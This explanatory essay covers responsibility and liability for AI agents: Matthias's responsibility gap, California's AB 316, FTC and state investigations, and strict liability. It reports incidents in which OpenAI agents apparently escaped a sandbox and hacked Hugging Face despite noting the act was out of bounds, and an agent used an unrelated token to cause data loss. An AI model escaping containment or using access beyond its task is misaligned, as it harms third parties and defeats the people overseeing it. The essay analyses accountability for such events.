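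The Associated Press warned journalists in September 2026 that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, it advised them to describe a system's function and performance instead, and to identify its makers and the people it might affect. The review's columnist agrees, and compares OpenAI's agents to a child in her family who worked out how to get onto a hotel's Wi-Fi. Her comparison counters talk of superintelligence, but it also likens software to a person.

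Two months later, the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) described a system that hacked into another company "on its own" after "escaping" from its sandbox. This is arguably consistent with the advice, since people also say that gas escapes, and "on its own" is accurate if it means that nobody ordered the attack. The article also names the company and sets out its alleged failures, which probably does more for accountability than replacing the word "escaping" would.

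### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias raised a problem that careful wording wouldn't solve. We usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they can know how it will behave and can control it. Matthias argued that it would be unfair to hold the makers of learning machines responsible, since they can't predict the machines' behaviour even in principle, and that the machines can't take responsibility either. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

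Experiments on training support part of this argument, because developers have repeatedly found behaviour they didn't expect. But a kind of harm is easier to foresee than a particular event. OpenAI's staff could hardly have guessed that agents would turn a software service into a message board. They did put the agents in a sandbox, which suggests they had foreseen the risk of an escape.

The main reply to Matthias is that people are responsible for choosing to deploy an unpredictable system. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a pedestrian at the moment of the crash, but he is to blame because he chose to drive. Similarly, a company knows when it can't predict what its agents will do, and can take this into account before deploying them.

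The reply works less well when the risk was reasonable to take. Suppose a hospital adopts a well-tested diagnostic system and monitors it properly, but a patient dies because of an error nobody had seen before. Matthias had this sort of case in mind, and perhaps nobody deserves blame for the death. The hospital or the manufacturer might still owe the family compensation.

Luck can also make equally blameworthy laboratories owe different compensation. If two laboratories run the same careless test and only one has an escape, only that laboratory has a victim to compensate.

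### What California's AB 316 forbids

California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) rules out one version of Matthias's argument in court. In a civil case, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect at the start of 2026. Because it covers users as well as developers, neither a firm in PocketOS's position nor the agent's developer could use this defense.

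The bill expressly leaves other arguments open. In a case like PocketOS's, they might look like this:

- **Causation.** The agent's developer could argue that the loss really came from storing the backups on the same volume as the live data.
- **Foreseeability.** A defendant could argue that nobody could reasonably have expected an agent to use a token unrelated to its task.
- **Comparative fault.** A defendant could argue that others share the blame. If a car rental firm lost $10,000 and a court found it 20% at fault for keeping no copy of its bookings, it would recover at most $8,000.

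The law therefore doesn't make a company liable merely because its AI did harm, as Common Dreams acknowledges in an essay that favours tougher penalties. The plaintiff still has to prove a case. A company can't argue that the AI caused the harm on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do, an argument close to Matthias's.

Companies also have defences that don't depend on an AI's autonomy. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports on 41 lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The plaintiffs say OpenAI should have alerted the authorities when its safety system flagged the killer's ChatGPT account. OpenAI and Sam Altman have asked a federal judge to dismiss the suits. They argue that the US constitution protects chatbot conversations as free speech, that they had no duty to warn the police,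 and that ChatGPT is an online service rather than a product. The last argument matters because a manufacturer can be liable for a product even if it took reasonable care.

Criminal law has a gap more like the one Matthias described. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan reports law professor Paul Ohm's testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Ohm agrees that agents' actions aren't independent of their creators, but says hacking laws are poorly suited to agents. The main federal law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer. If nobody at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's systems, prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone had violated it. AB 316 doesn't help them, because it is a state law about civil cases.

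### The FTC and the states

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, said at an event on 25 September 2026 that he would resist describing agents as actors that "break loose" with "wills and desires of their own". The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* quotes his argument that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Ferguson added that audit trails had shown AI systems carrying out the instructions they were given.

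That factual claim doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack well, since the agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. Basing liability on the instructions would also leave out the hardest cases, in which someone tells a tool to do one thing and it does another. Ferguson's conclusion is easier to defend if it rests on the company's decision to run the agents.

Ferguson's position has changed less than it might seem. Zweifel-Keegan recalls that in 2024 Ferguson opposed an FTC penalty against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. By that account, Ferguson didn't think the agency should punish a developer for what others might do with a general tool. The July attack was different because no outside user was involved and the harm had already happened.

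The FTC's investigation covers the whole industry. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites a person with knowledge of the inquiry, who said it began before OpenAI disclosed the attack and would look for unfair or deceptive practices. In October a spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An investigation isn't an accusation, and by early November the FTC had announced no legal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

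In August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month. On 16 November, California became the first state to sue OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks (Reuters, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*). The state accuses the company of misleading consumers and creating a public nuisance, and wants a court to order safer testing. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the suit singles the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

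### Holding a company responsible for what it couldn't control

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses both descriptions against OpenAI. The state dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It blames a flawed testing environment and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two descriptions are compatible because, according to the state, design and commercial incentives caused the loss of control.

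OpenAI has called the attack unprecedented, but an unprecedented attack can still be foreseeable. The state points out that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A company's warnings about losing control can therefore be used as evidence against it if it later claims that nobody saw the danger.

Other accusers base their claims on loss of control. Four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, are suing five AI companies over "loss of control" events in which models acted without human intervention (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). In August, a coalition of attorneys general blamed OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe, in a letter quoted by City & State PA (2026). On that wording, OpenAI would be responsible whether it couldn't control its agents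 or didn't try.

The law has long held some people responsible for things they couldn't control. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner hadn't been careless himself, since he had hired engineers and contractors to build the reservoir, but the court made him pay because he had brought something dangerous onto his land. Lawyers call this strict liability. Readers who blame Victor Frankenstein also hold him responsible for a creature he could no longer control, but they do so because he was at fault for abandoning it.

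Strict liability would also change companies' incentives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test is worth $2 million to a company but has a 5% chance of doing $100 million of damage to others, or $5 million on average. Precautions costing $1 million would cut that chance to 0.5%.

| Rule | Average gain without precautions | Average gain with precautions |
|---|---|---|
| The company never pays | $2 million | $1 million |
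| The company always pays | −$3 million | $0.5 million |

Taking precautions saves a company money if it always has to pay for the harm, but not if it never does. A negligence rule could have the same effect as strict liability if courts could tell which precautions were reasonable, but outsiders seldom see the records they would need to prove that a company had skipped one. The objection to strict liability is that it also makes careful companies pay, which could discourage useful work that mostly benefits other people.

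Both rules depend on the company being able to pay. A company worth $10 billion that could cause $100 billion in damage would have reason to consider only a tenth of the harm. No court could award damages after the kind of catastrophe Yudkowsky and Soares predict, so people who share their fear want governments to stop the dangerous work beforehand.
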